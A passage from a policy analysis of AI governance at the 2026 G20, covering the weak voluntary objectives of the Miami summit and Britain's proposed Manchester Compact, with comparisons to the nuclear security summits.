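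CSIS draws a second warning from the nuclear case. When nuclear security was a technical subject, disputes over disarmament rarely affected it. Once leaders took it up, those disputes delayed agreement on the 2012 communiqué until days before the summit, and worsening relations between Washington and Moscow ended Russian participation. Technical cooperation between AI institutes could suffer similarly if leaders take it up. The Oxford Martin paper identifies a related danger in relying on the network of institutes, since China is not a member and might feel excluded.

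Published compliance reports would be simpler to introduce, because outsiders could write them without anyone's permission. The reviews of the G20's Brisbane growth strategies would be a better model than the Toronto scores, because the reviews left out work already under way. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes the AI summits as a major source of voluntary commitments and finds little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI work better.

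### AI at the 2026 G20

The G20 leaders have not yet made any pledges in Miami, where they will meet on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026). The preparations show how much the sponsor matters. American officials pressed other governments to bring commitments to the nuclear summits, but this year, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports, they have pressed them not to create new AI oversight bodies. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

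The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) announced a joint text that ministers agreed on in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at the start of September. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes the text's aims as faster innovation, investment and growth. A separate document, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026, G20 Research Group copy), concentrates on productivity, industry and the workforce.

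The accompanying goals are weak by the standards analysts apply to summit pledges. One goal in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) is to "encourage the voluntary sharing of information" about skills and the use of AI at work. "Encourage" is about as weak as "urge", which the Toronto analysts usually do not count as a commitment. A government could meet this goal by publishing a website. Companies and research institutions support the objectives voluntarily.

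The Miami summit looks unlikely to produce a stronger text. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had stripped down the agenda. On 4 December, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (RIA Novosti, 2026) quoted a Russian ambassador as saying that negotiators still disagreed about several sections of the draft declaration.

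### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after Miami and wants a much more ambitious agreement on AI. In September, Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global deal (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four aims:

- People can control AI systems, notice when something is going wrong, and step in.
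- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Without them, the first and last aims would be almost impossible to score, because they describe a good outcome without specifying what any government must do. The G20's promise on "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies had the same weakness. The aim on incidents could become much more precise. A British cyber security bill, which the government mentioned in the same announcement, would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A similar time limit for AI incidents would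 let outsiders see who had complied.

Independent checking is the aim closest to the institutes' work. Only seven of the G20's 21 members definitely have an institute of the kind announced around the AI summits. Many of the others would need new staff, help from abroad or private auditors before they could check developers. Britain's offer of expertise could make a national pledge more realistic for them, as American help did for countries with unwanted uranium.

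Agreement will be hard to reach. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable among the obstacles. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States wants no new governing institutions. The four aims do not require a new governing institution, which leaves some room for compromise.

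Politico compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 in 2009, when Britain last chaired it and leaders agreed to strengthen financial regulation. That precedent is encouraging in one respect, because the Financial Stability Board, founded that year, still works. Its chair warned G20 finance ministers in 2026 about cyberattacks that use AI. But Brown acted during a crisis that had already hit every large economy, and the US government also wanted the new body.

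If consensus fails, Britain could gather a smaller group around precise promises, as countries did with gift baskets. The title of the Greek article calls this a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could agree on testing standards and help its members build institutes. The nuclear record suggests it would do best by promising a specific product by a deadline. Its reach would be limited without the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, much as the last nuclear summit could do little about Russia's stocks.

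The British government is putting an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Delaying the law may help British negotiators avoid rules that clash with a later agreement. But if the agreement failed or was vague, the British institute would still lack the legal power to demand access to models.
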